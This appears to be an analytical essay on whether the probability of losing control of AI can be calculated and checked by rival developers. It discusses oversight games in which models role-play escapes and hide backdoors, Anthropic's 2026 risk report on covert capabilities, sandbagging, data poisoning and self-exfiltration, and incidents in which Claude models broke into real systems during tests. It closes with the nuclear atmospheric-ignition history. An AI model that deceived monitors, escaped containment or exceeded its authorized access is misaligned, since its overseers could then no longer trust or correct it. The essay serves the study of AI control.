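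The companies did particularly badly on risk tolerance, the maximum risk that a company is willing to accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several companies say how severe a harm must be to count, but not how likely it may be. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, and it has no equivalent threshold for loss of control. Google DeepMind describes its thresholds for misaligned AI as exploratory and gives no criteria for acceptable risk with them. None of the twelve companies combines probability and severity in its tolerance.

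The companies are also vague about observable limits, which might matter even to someone who thinks probabilities are meaningless. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and many rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". None sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Only four scored as high as 50% for a clear policy of halting development when protections fall short.

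These scores describe documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Some scores are also out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed. They still give reason to doubt that observable limits are easy to write down.

The Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks also included an escape clause that let each company consider marginal risk, the part of the total risk that its own actions add or remove. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer had already built an equally dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, its own contribution to the risk would be small, and it might lower its requirements. If every competitor reserves this right, one developer's lapse could lead all the others to loosen their standards.

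Advocates of calculation also reply that someone must choose where each limit lies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) puts the choice of criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone analyzes a particular danger. Stelling and colleagues want developers to show through risk modeling that each pair of thresholds keeps the remaining risk within the developer's tolerance. They also argue that a company with no stated tolerance still has one, implied by the protections it chooses, and that outsiders struggle to examine this implied tolerance.

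Suppose two companies agree that the chance of a model escaping unnoticed must be no more than 0.1%, and are negotiating over how often their monitors may miss an attempt. A company that puts the chance of an attempt at 1% can accept monitors that miss one attempt in ten, while a company that puts it at 50% will insist on monitors that miss no more than one in 500. Their fifty-fold disagreement about the chance of an attempt has become an equally large disagreement about the monitors.

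They can still settle on the stricter limit if it places little burden on either company. If it would delay a product by a year, the more optimistic company will ask why it should accept the delay to prevent something so unlikely, and they will be arguing about probabilities again. Limits work best without an agreed figure when caution is only a small burden, or when both sides would choose similar limits anyway. The record of containment failures that the scientists requested might eventually help with the harder cases by giving forecasters some of the observations they now lack, at least for minor incidents.

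### Arguing over the number

A published figure also gives opponents something to attack. Huang told the podcast host Ezra Klein that Hinton's estimate was "not grounded on science", according to Scribner. He called such predictions hurtful and said they could scare young people away from college. He also suspected AI leaders who issue warnings of having ulterior motives, according to the title of Hong's article. His own 0% has no better scientific basis than Hinton's 10%, and it is a reckless forecast because the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that then happens.

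Two governments could agree on a figure and still draw opposite conclusions about whether to act, because people can take the same figure to mean different things. Axios explains that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The public hears it more as airline passengers would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. They would reserve the label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower.

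If a treaty attached obligations to the figure, the parties would have a reason to tune it. The company in the earlier event-tree example multiplied 10%, 20% and 50% to get 1%. Changing these inputs to 5%, 10% and 40% would lower the answer to 0.2%, even though no input would drop by more than half. A competitor would struggle to prove that any of the new inputs was wrong. An analyst who wanted a higher answer could raise the inputs in the same way.

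Developers can tune limits as well. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. In July it had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. Observers could see the change because xAI had written the thresholds down. Publishing a calculation would make changes visible in the same way, so a competitor that had derived its own figure could ask why the chance of a missed attempt had halved since the previous version.

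### Where the views part

The dispute depends on the answers to five questions. Can anyone calculate a figure for loss of control with so little observation and theory to work from? Do different teams' calculations share errors that would go unnoticed if their results agreed? Do separate calculations agree, or do they differ as much as the tournament's forecasts did? If they agree, do rivals believe them, or does each suspect the other of choosing convenient assumptions? If rivals accept the same figure, does it change what they do?

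## Can a loss-of-control figure be calculated?

Several groups have tried to estimate the risk of losing control of AI more systematically than by intuition. Engels and colleagues had AI models play games in which one system supervised another, and estimated how often supervision of a stronger system would fail. Anthropic split the risk from its own models into parts and rated each part. Other analysts multiplied together their best guesses about the steps that lead to catastrophe. A rival could redo the games on an ordinary research budget, but it would need Anthropic's confidential records to redo that company's assessment. It could redo the multiplication using only its own opinions about each step.

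### Oversight as a game

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a contest between a "Guard", which supervises, and a "Houdini", which is usually more capable and tries to get round the supervision. They measure skill with Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Only the gap between two ratings matters. If the overseer is rated E_G and its opponent E_H, the overseer's probability of winning is

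p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equally rated players each win half the time. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so an overseer rated 400 points above its opponent wins ten games in eleven, and one rated 400 points below wins one in eleven.

The models played four games. In Mafia, a group tries to identify the one player secretly working against it. In Debate, a judge hears two AI debaters defend opposite answers to a question. In Backdoor Code, an overseer inspects computer programs for deliberately hidden flaws. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company role-plays an escape while a monitor tries to prevent it. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent.

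Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. In Debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from general ability than overseers did, because more capable attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked, not because they hid flaws better.

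A weak overseer has little hope of controlling a far stronger system directly, which is why the paper relies on chains of gradually stronger overseers. Every link has to hold, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each link:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps to the chain makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the system at the top is 800 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds a point of skill at the game, and the game favors overseers by 400 points when both sides are equally capable. With a single step, the overseer trails by 400 points in the game and succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each contest is even, so the chain succeeds 25% of the time. Four steps give the best result, 33%. With six steps, the success rate falls to 31%.

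Engels and colleagues calculated success rates for the four real games from the slopes they had measured, using the best chain. When the system at the top was 400 points more capable than the first overseer, the rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate rate is close to chance, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time.

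### From the games to a half-life

The Compton constant is the probability that oversight fails, or one minus its success rate. Engels and colleagues write that the overseer's probability of winning would estimate the chance of escape, which must be a slip. Subtracting the success rates from one gives about 48% for Debate, 87% for Mafia, 90% for Backdoor Code and 91% for Wargames. Three of these are close to the 90% that Tegmark announced, but Engels and colleagues do not present any of them as the Compton constant. They first want the method applied to more realistic settings, such as the training processes that companies use.

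They have good reasons to be cautious. They instructed the models to be deceptive, and a model that deceives on request may behave differently from one that became deceptive in training. A third AI model decided whether each escape in Wargames had succeeded, and describing an escape is very different from carrying it out. The hidden flaws in Backdoor Code were often obvious to humans. The models also played only single steps, and multiplying those results assumes the steps are independent, when one overseer's mistake might make the next overseer untrustworthy. Some of these simplifications favor the attacker and others the overseer, so it isn't clear whether realistic games would produce a higher or lower figure.

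Because the risk recurs with every round of oversight, Engels and colleagues also define the control half-life, the time after which the chance of still having control has fallen to one half. For a Compton constant p and an interval τ between rounds, it is

t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With one round a year, lowering the Compton constant from 10% to 0.1% lengthens the half-life from about 6.6 years to about 693 years. If the constant were 90%, control would probably end in the first round.

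Modest errors in the ratings change the half-life a great deal. In a single step, an overseer rated 800 points above its opponent fails about 1% of the time, which gives a half-life of about 70 years at one round a year. If its true lead is 600 points, it fails about 3% of the time and the half-life is 22 years. A failure rate of 0.1% requires a lead of about 1,200 points.

Measuring such leads takes many games. Each pair of models played Wargames 50 times. An overseer that fails 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of winning all 50 games, and one that fails 3% of the time still has about a 21% chance. A perfect record would therefore do little to distinguish a half-life of 70 years from one of 22. Aviation and nuclear regulators ask for failure rates far below 1%, and testing for such rates directly would take many thousands of games.

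A competitor that doubted the results could check them fairly easily, because Engels and colleagues published their formulas and the instructions they gave the models. For an independent recalculation, the competitor would have to start by choosing its own games, since rerunning the same ones would only repeat the calculation. The choice of games can change the result greatly, as the four games they used give failure rates from 48% to 91%. Even within one game, Debate, the result depends on the questions. Judges with more general ability did better on three sets of questions, but on another, BoolQ, general ability made little difference to the ratings of either judges or debaters.

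Better experiments would need the companies' help. Engels and colleagues would have liked to train models to behave adversarially over time, but outsiders cannot retrain many of the models they tested. Nobody can measure how far ahead of its overseers a future superintelligence will be, so an analyst has to assume both the size of that gap and that the straight lines fitted to today's models continue across it.

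### Anthropic's assessment of its own models

Anthropic has a record of how its models behave when they do real work inside the company, which no game can provide. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by July 15, chiefly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. The report's section on misalignment comes closer to a calculation than most company documents do.

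Anthropic assesses the catastrophic harm expected from misaligned models after safeguards are applied. Roughly, a model is misaligned if something in its processing could affect its output and a reasonable person who fully understood that processing would object to it, though honest mistakes don't count. Anthropic considers eight pathways to catastrophe. In one, a model copies itself out of the company and operates on its own. In others, it quietly underperforms at safety research, poisons the training data of its successors or undermines decisions in a major government.

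Anthropic then divides the risk on these pathways by the kind of misalignment that might cause it. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it would appear only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. Each kind contributes the product of its chance of occurring (P), the expected harm if it occurs (H) and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent (U). With K, V and C standing for known, pervasive and context-dependent misalignment, the risk is

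R = P_K H_K U_K + P_V H_V U_V + P_C H_C U_C

Anthropic fills in this formula with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | No separate rating | Low, allowing for the chance that it doesn't occur | Likely |

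*Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on the document, points out that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. A competitor would have to invent definitions to redo the calculation. For pervasive misalignment, one reader might interpret "very unlikely" as 0.1%, assume a 10% chance that such a model would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and expect safeguards to prevent 70% of those catastrophes. The resulting risk is 0.003%. Another might choose 2%, 50% and 50%, which gives 0.5%. Both readers are using the words in ordinary ways, but their answers differ by a factor of more than 160.

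Even Anthropic has mixed up neighboring ratings. It released Mythos 5 with a system card, a technical description of the model and its safety tests. The card's summary listed the alignment risk as "low", while the main text listed it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. Seven weeks later, it raised the rating itself from "very low" to "low".

That increase came from outside the formula. Axios reported that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and according to thezvi, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. So a competitor that accepted every claim about the three kinds of misalignment and combined them as Anthropic did would have reached a different answer from the one Anthropic published.

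thezvi also found a simpler problem. Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a backdoor that a person plants in a model, as "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk could never have been "very low".

The rating is also only loosely comparable with the previous one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, which gave the "very low" rating, assessed "sabotage" and organized its case around different claims. The rise from "very low" to "low" therefore reflects changes in the method as well as in the models and the evidence.

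### Would Anthropic have noticed?

Most of the ratings depend on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A model with such capabilities could plan and act against the company's wishes without its monitors noticing. Anthropic's evidence is that its models did poorly on tests of whether they could do difficult reasoning without writing it down, leave incriminating thoughts out of their written reasoning, disguise what they were doing, and misbehave selectively.

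This claim matters so much because Anthropic's main reason for thinking that severe hidden misalignment is rare is that it hasn't found any. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the company would have been to find it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 5% probability that a model is severely misaligned. If tests and monitoring would reveal the problem 90% of the time, a clean record cuts the probability to about 0.5%. If the model hides the problem well enough that they would reveal it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 4%. Two analysts could therefore accept all of Anthropic's test results and still reach estimates almost eight times apart, because they disagree about what the tests can detect.

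Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of the report that the models could have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that many of its other claims would then fail. thezvi thinks Anthropic's assessment of these capabilities is probably right for now, but he worries that the supporting evidence comes from tests, since a model with strong covert capabilities might recognize a test and conceal them.

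Recent incidents give some idea of what Anthropic notices. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found the fourth incident, which dated from January, in the missed set.

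This is evidence about the chance of detection, the input on which the two imaginary analysts disagreed, though it doesn't show that Claude was hiding anything. An incident that nobody was trying to conceal went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's later search was much more thorough. The company searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as serious as these four. However, the search looked for a particular kind of accident and relied on one of the company's own models to judge the results.

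The safeguard ratings raise a related difficulty because they depend on how many times a misaligned model would attempt harm. Anthropic argues that such a model would need many attempts to do catastrophic harm, that many of them would be monitored, and that the company would catch at least one and intervene. If monitors catch 10% of attempts, a model that makes 30 independent attempts has a 96% chance of being caught at least once, but the chance is only 10% if it waits for one good opportunity. thezvi doubts that a dangerous attempt would necessarily stand out from the milder misbehavior that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

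He rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. If a model were misaligned across a broad range of situations and nobody knew, the company's monitoring would already have failed badly, and there would be little reason to expect it to work when the model did something catastrophic. This objection would apply even if Anthropic used numbers, because the share of harm that safeguards miss has to be estimated for a world in which the misalignment has gone unnoticed. That share is probably much larger there than under ordinary conditions.

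thezvi also doubts that the eight pathways are enough. Anthropic designed its safeguards with those pathways in mind, so their success there is a poor guide to how they would handle something unexpected. In a security failure at OpenAI earlier in 2026, he argues, most of the damage was incidental to what the AI was trying to do, whereas Anthropic's analysis concentrates on intentional harm.

Reading the report made him slightly less confident that the risk is low, because he had expected better arguments. He leans toward a rating of "medium", although he agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. As an outsider, he admits that he can't evaluate some of the claims about training, but any competitor could have raised his objections to the arithmetic from the published text alone.

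### What a rival would have to see

A competitor that wanted to replace Anthropic's words with its own numbers would need to know how often the models misbehave, how much of their activity the monitors cover and how often the monitors miss something. The report contains some of this information, but important parts are not public. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, asked Anthropic how many times in the past year a model deployed inside the company had acted outside its authorized container, the closed environment it is supposed to work in. In September he wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, complaining that the company had not answered the question in its reply or released the logs he had requested. Without that number, a competitor has no base rate for one of the most relevant kinds of event.

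Outside reviewers see more than the public but often can't share what they learn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company gave the evaluators far more access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is understandable, but it is a serious obstacle to Tegmark's proposal, because those developers are supposed to do the recalculating.

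Access to the company's own account of its safeguards might not be enough either. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with contractors. Anthropic rated the risk in this area "very low" in February, while the filters were still off, and revised that rating to "low" in August. A competitor that had recalculated the risk in February from Anthropic's description of its safeguards would have made the same mistake. It would have needed to inspect the systems themselves to catch the error.

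Each company could instead apply the formula to its own models, for which it has all the records. But their figures would then cover different models, so a match would be little evidence that either figure was right.

Even a perfect recalculation of Anthropic's assessment would not answer Tegmark's question, which concerns superintelligence. The report covers models that existed in July 2026, including how they might corrupt their successors. In a separate part on AI that automates research, Anthropic considers dangers that could extend to humanity losing control of civilization. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic says the probabilities are hard to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood".

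### Multiplying judgments

For systems that nobody has built yet, analysts have to rely on judgment. The best-known attempt to do this step by step is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that can plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks | 65% |
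| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building versions that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building versions that do but are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

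Multiplying the probabilities of the first five steps gives about 5.4%, an estimate of the chance of permanent loss of control by 2070. Including the sixth step reduces the figure to about 5%. A year later Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Anyone can check the multiplication, but the answer depends almost entirely on a few steps for which there is hardly any data. A critic could keep the first two probabilities and change the next three to other values that aren't outlandish. Changing them to 20%, 50% and 20% lowers the chance of permanent loss of control to about 1%, while changing them to 70%, 80% and 70% raises it to about 20%.

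One response is to use a range of estimates for each step instead of a single number. The 2022 essay *Dissolving AI Risk* did this with Carlsmith's steps. It took estimates from a survey, repeatedly drew one at random for each step, and multiplied the draws together. Its main result was a risk of 1.6%, far below most estimates people give when asked directly.

Much of the difference comes from how the essay summarizes the simulations. Consider a model with three steps, in which each step's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the steps vary independently, there are eight equally likely combinations, and their products run from 0.1% to 72.9%, with most of them small. The geometric mean of these products, a kind of average that gives more weight to small values, is 2.7%. Their ordinary average is 12.5%, which is the overall probability of catastrophe for someone who doesn't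 know which combination is real. The 1.6% in *Dissolving AI Risk* is more like the 2.7%. It describes a typical simulated world and leaves out much of the risk from the minority of worlds in which nearly every step is likely.

Whether the steps are independent matters just as much. If whatever makes one step likely also makes the others likely, so that all three are at 10% or all three are at 90%, the average rises to 36.5%. Such a link is plausible for AI, because if it is very hard to build systems that don't seek power, it is probably also hard to stop the ones that do. Two rivals could therefore agree on the range for every step, yet one could calculate 12.5% by treating the steps as independent and the other 36.5% by treating them as linked.

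*AI Survival Stories*, a 2026 taxonomy of ways humanity might survive, reverses this kind of model by calculating the chance that all four routes to survival fail. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research that would make it so. If extremely powerful AI arrives, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system whose goals would. Someone who gives each route a 50% chance of failing, assuming the others have failed, gets a 6% risk of destruction. At 80% the risk is 41%, and at 90% it is 66%.

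A model's structure seems to influence people's answers. Carlsmith's model multiplies the probabilities of the steps to disaster, so moderate doubt about each step makes disaster look unlikely. The survival model instead multiplies the probabilities that each route to safety fails, and moderate doubt about those routes makes disaster look likely. A logically consistent person would get the same answer from both models, at least for the same event and period, but few people's intuitions are that consistent. Rivals could each fill in both models to see how much of their agreement comes from the form of the model.

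Models like these are by far the easiest to recalculate, because a rival needs no secret data or laboratory. They also help locate disagreements. If two companies give similar answers for three of the survival routes, but one thinks detection is 30% likely to fail and the other thinks 90%, they know which question to study. Neither can observe the true probability, though, so a second set of judgments is a much weaker check than a second set of measurements would be.

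### How firm the inputs are

All three kinds of calculation involve prediction, and Carlsmith's model consists almost entirely of predictions. The oversight games produce measurements, but an analyst still has to predict how they relate to a superintelligence. Anthropic's assessment has the most direct evidence, but it depends on the prediction that a dangerous model would have shown detectable signs of being dangerous.

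Measurements are also becoming harder to trust. Casper and Mindermann report that the ability and tendency of AI systems to undermine control are "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". A model that can detect when it is being tested might understate what it can do, or behave well only during the test. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify how the oversight works. A rival recalculating the risk from such evaluations would have to assess both the AI that ran them and the AI being tested.

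Anthropic's case is especially sensitive to this problem because it depends on the company's models being poor at hiding misbehavior. In the earlier example, a clean record reduced a 5% probability of severe misalignment to about 0.5% when tests and monitoring would reveal the problem 90% of the time. If better hiding lowers that detection rate to 50%, an equally clean record leaves a probability of 2.6%. A company that kept using the old detection rate would still calculate 0.5% and miss the fivefold increase in risk.

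## Do separate calculations share mistakes? Atmospheric ignition and Castle Bravo

If two rivals both used the outdated detection rate, their estimates would agree but both be too low. The history of nuclear weapons gives some idea of how easily this could happen. Between 1942 and 1979, American physicists repeatedly asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, the question on which Tegmark modeled his proposal. They got the right answer, but the early checkers all worked for one government, in secret and often alongside one another, so they could easily have shared a mistake.

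### Teller's question

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of theoretical physicists in Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a more powerful weapon, in which the heat of an atomic bomb would make light nuclei fuse. He asked what the same heat would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can release energy when they fuse, and if that energy made neighboring nitrogen fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

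Oppenheimer was so alarmed that he took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion in stars, worked on the problem himself. In a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". He thought he had convinced Teller very quickly, and Oppenheimer after the Michigan trip.

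Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. This is the story's clearest success for recalculation, because a second physicist caught errors the first had missed. Bethe was hardly neutral, since he later said he hadn't believed the idea "from the first minute", but by his account Teller accepted the correction.

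Neither man had the most important piece of data, which was how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), nobody had measured it, so Bethe could call ignition very improbable but not impossible. Compton recalled in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer concluded more experiments were necessary.

### The 1946 report

At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to another physicist, Emil Konopinski. Teller, Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946, thirteen months after the Trinity test.

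A fire spreads only if the burning material produces heat faster than the heat escapes. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated how much energy fusing nitrogen would release at each temperature and how much the hot air would lose.

The physicists didn't know how readily nitrogen fuses, so they deliberately overestimated it. They treated each nucleus as a target of its full geometric size, assumed that every hit caused fusion, and assumed that each fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they considered realistic. In one version of the calculation, they also ignored the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which prevents most slow collisions from causing fusion. They compared the energy produced with the energy lost when hot electrons emit X-rays. Air is so transparent to these X-rays that their energy escapes instead of keeping the reaction going.

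They called the ratio of energy lost to energy released the "safety factor". If it fell below 1, the reaction could spread. It declined as the temperature rose, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees Celsius.

This margin is thin by itself. If nitrogen fused 60% more readily than they had assumed, gains would match losses at that temperature. But their assumptions were already extreme, and no bomb could get the air nearly that hot. To stop the energy from leaking away, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air with a 57-meter radius. By the report's figures, that would take well over 1,000 metric tons of completely fissioned fuel, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a fireball that large, light would also carry off extra energy after colliding with the electrons, an effect Compton had discovered.

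Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless concluded that they could not exclude a more complicated way for the atmosphere to burn. They described further work as "highly desirable" because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

It is unclear how much of this they had worked out before Trinity. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, and Bethe insisted to Horgan that the question was settled before the test. Teller was less emphatic, telling the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because their conclusions then involved longer extrapolations from known facts. But he was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had reason to stress how much their knowledge had improved.

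The report was not an independent recalculation. Konopinski had attended the Berkeley meeting, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), and one of his co-authors was Edward Teller, who had raised the alarm. Bethe and Teller had also both calculated fusion rates using George Gamow's formula for how often nuclei overcome their repulsion. If the formula had been badly wrong for nitrogen, both men's estimates could have been wrong.

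The version of the calculation that ignored repulsion protected against an error in Gamow's formula, because it didn't use the formula. A second team that relied on the formula would have provided no such protection, however carefully it worked. For AI, the equivalent would be to recalculate the risk assuming that monitors catch nothing, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

### The number credited to Compton

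The odds usually credited to Compton, slightly less than one in three million, are a misquotation of a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in The American Weekly, a Sunday newspaper supplement.

Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. According to Buck, Compton said he would not proceed if calculation showed the chances were more than "approximately three in one million". She wrote that "Calculation proved the figures slightly less" and that the project continued. Three in one million was therefore Compton's limit, and the only result she reported was that the risk fell below it.

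Someone later changed three in one million to one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Horgan also gives this second figure. In the retelling, Compton's limit also became a calculated probability.

Even Buck's version may be unreliable. Nautilus points out that many of her quotations from Compton repeat his 1956 memoirs almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen Bethe's calculations, or Konopinski's much better ones. Bethe was speaking decades after the event, but the 1946 report supports him to some extent, because it contains no probability. Getting from a safety factor of 1.6 to a probability would have required an estimate of how likely the report's argument was to be wrong, and the report does not include one.

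The Compton constant is thus named after a figure that, on the best evidence, nobody calculated. If Buck was right about the limit, Compton decided how much risk he would accept before he knew how large it was. Almost none of the AI companies in Stelling and colleagues' review had done this with any precision.

### Who could check, and when

Secrecy limited the checking from the start. *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion* (Chadwick and Reed, 2024) describes a letter from September 1942 in which Compton, the head of a major laboratory, asked permission to consult Fermi, Eugene Wigner and Samuel Allison about Oppenheimer's findings on the hydrogen bomb. He trusted them because he thought they were more practical than the Berkeley theorists. His superiors first refused because the findings would be shown to foreign-born scientists, but they later agreed.

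In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) criticizes the ignition study because nobody outside the project reviewed it, and because the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb, which made them vulnerable to motivated thinking. He suggests that a separate team of atomic scientists could have analyzed the problem to see whether they found the same reasons for thinking the bomb safe, and that a "red team" could have made the strongest case against proceeding.

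Scientists without access were not always reassured. Before the first underwater bomb test, in 1946, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about the danger that the explosion would ignite the water. He admitted that he was no expert in nuclear physics. He worried more that outsiders would find the argument for running even a slight risk very weak, and that a scandal could turn the public against science. A Soviet physicist would have had much more reason for suspicion than Bridgman, an American with no interest in obstructing his own country's program.

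The most valuable later check was a measurement. In August 1950, seven months after President Truman announced that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, the physicist Alexander Zucker arrived at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where he built a particle accelerator to study collisions between nitrogen nuclei. According to a history published by Y-12, he and Harry Reynolds found that the nuclei fused too rarely to make ignition a credible threat. Wiescher and Langanke confirm that nitrogen fused less readily than the 1946 report had assumed.

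Every earlier calculation had needed a guess at this quantity, so the experiment tested an assumption they all shared. Another theoretical calculation could easily have repeated that assumption. Zucker recalled that, for security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the data were of interest. Y-12's history gives the impression that he knew the purpose, so it isn't clear how complete the secrecy was. If the secrecy worked, the experimenters were less likely to favor the answer their employer wanted, because they didn't know which answer that was.

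Reynolds, Scott and Zucker published work from this research in an open journal in September 1953 (*Nuclear Reactions with Energetic Nitrogen Ions*), after the United States had tested its first hydrogen bomb.

In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the subject by warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a bomb might ignite the air and the oceans. He took Buck's three in a million as the calculated probability and asked for someone to redo the analysis on a modern computer. Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Roger Batzel, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, told the US energy department much the same, but his letter was classified and so could not reassure the public.

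Dudley was wrong about the danger, but his request seems to have led to the most complete public answer. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore published a paper in *Physical Review A* showing that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear explosion. They calculated that for one to spread through the oceans, the water would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded about 50 megatons.

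Any physicist in any country could examine that paper. The 1946 report had remained secret until 1973, according to Nautilus, or 1979, according to Wiescher and Langanke. A rival government therefore had to wait about three decades to read the main American argument that the tests could not destroy the world.

Germany came closest to providing a rival's view during the war. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and later wrote that he never got a final answer. As Ord points out, the Germans were worried about fission and the Americans about fusion, so even if the two sides had exchanged results, they would have been comparing different catastrophes.

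The ignition study therefore gives good evidence that repeated work can find errors and settle a technical question, but almost none that it can build trust between rivals. Its checkers also shared an omission. Wiescher told Advanced Science News (*Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?*, 2024) that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had overlooked that neutrons from the bombs would turn some of the nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in atmospheric carbon. The oversight did not affect the danger of ignition, but it was easy to share because everyone was concentrating on whether the air would burn.

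### Castle Bravo

Eight years after the ignition report, scientists at Los Alamos greatly underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The test, named Castle Bravo, took place on March 1, 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Ord puts it at 5, but the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

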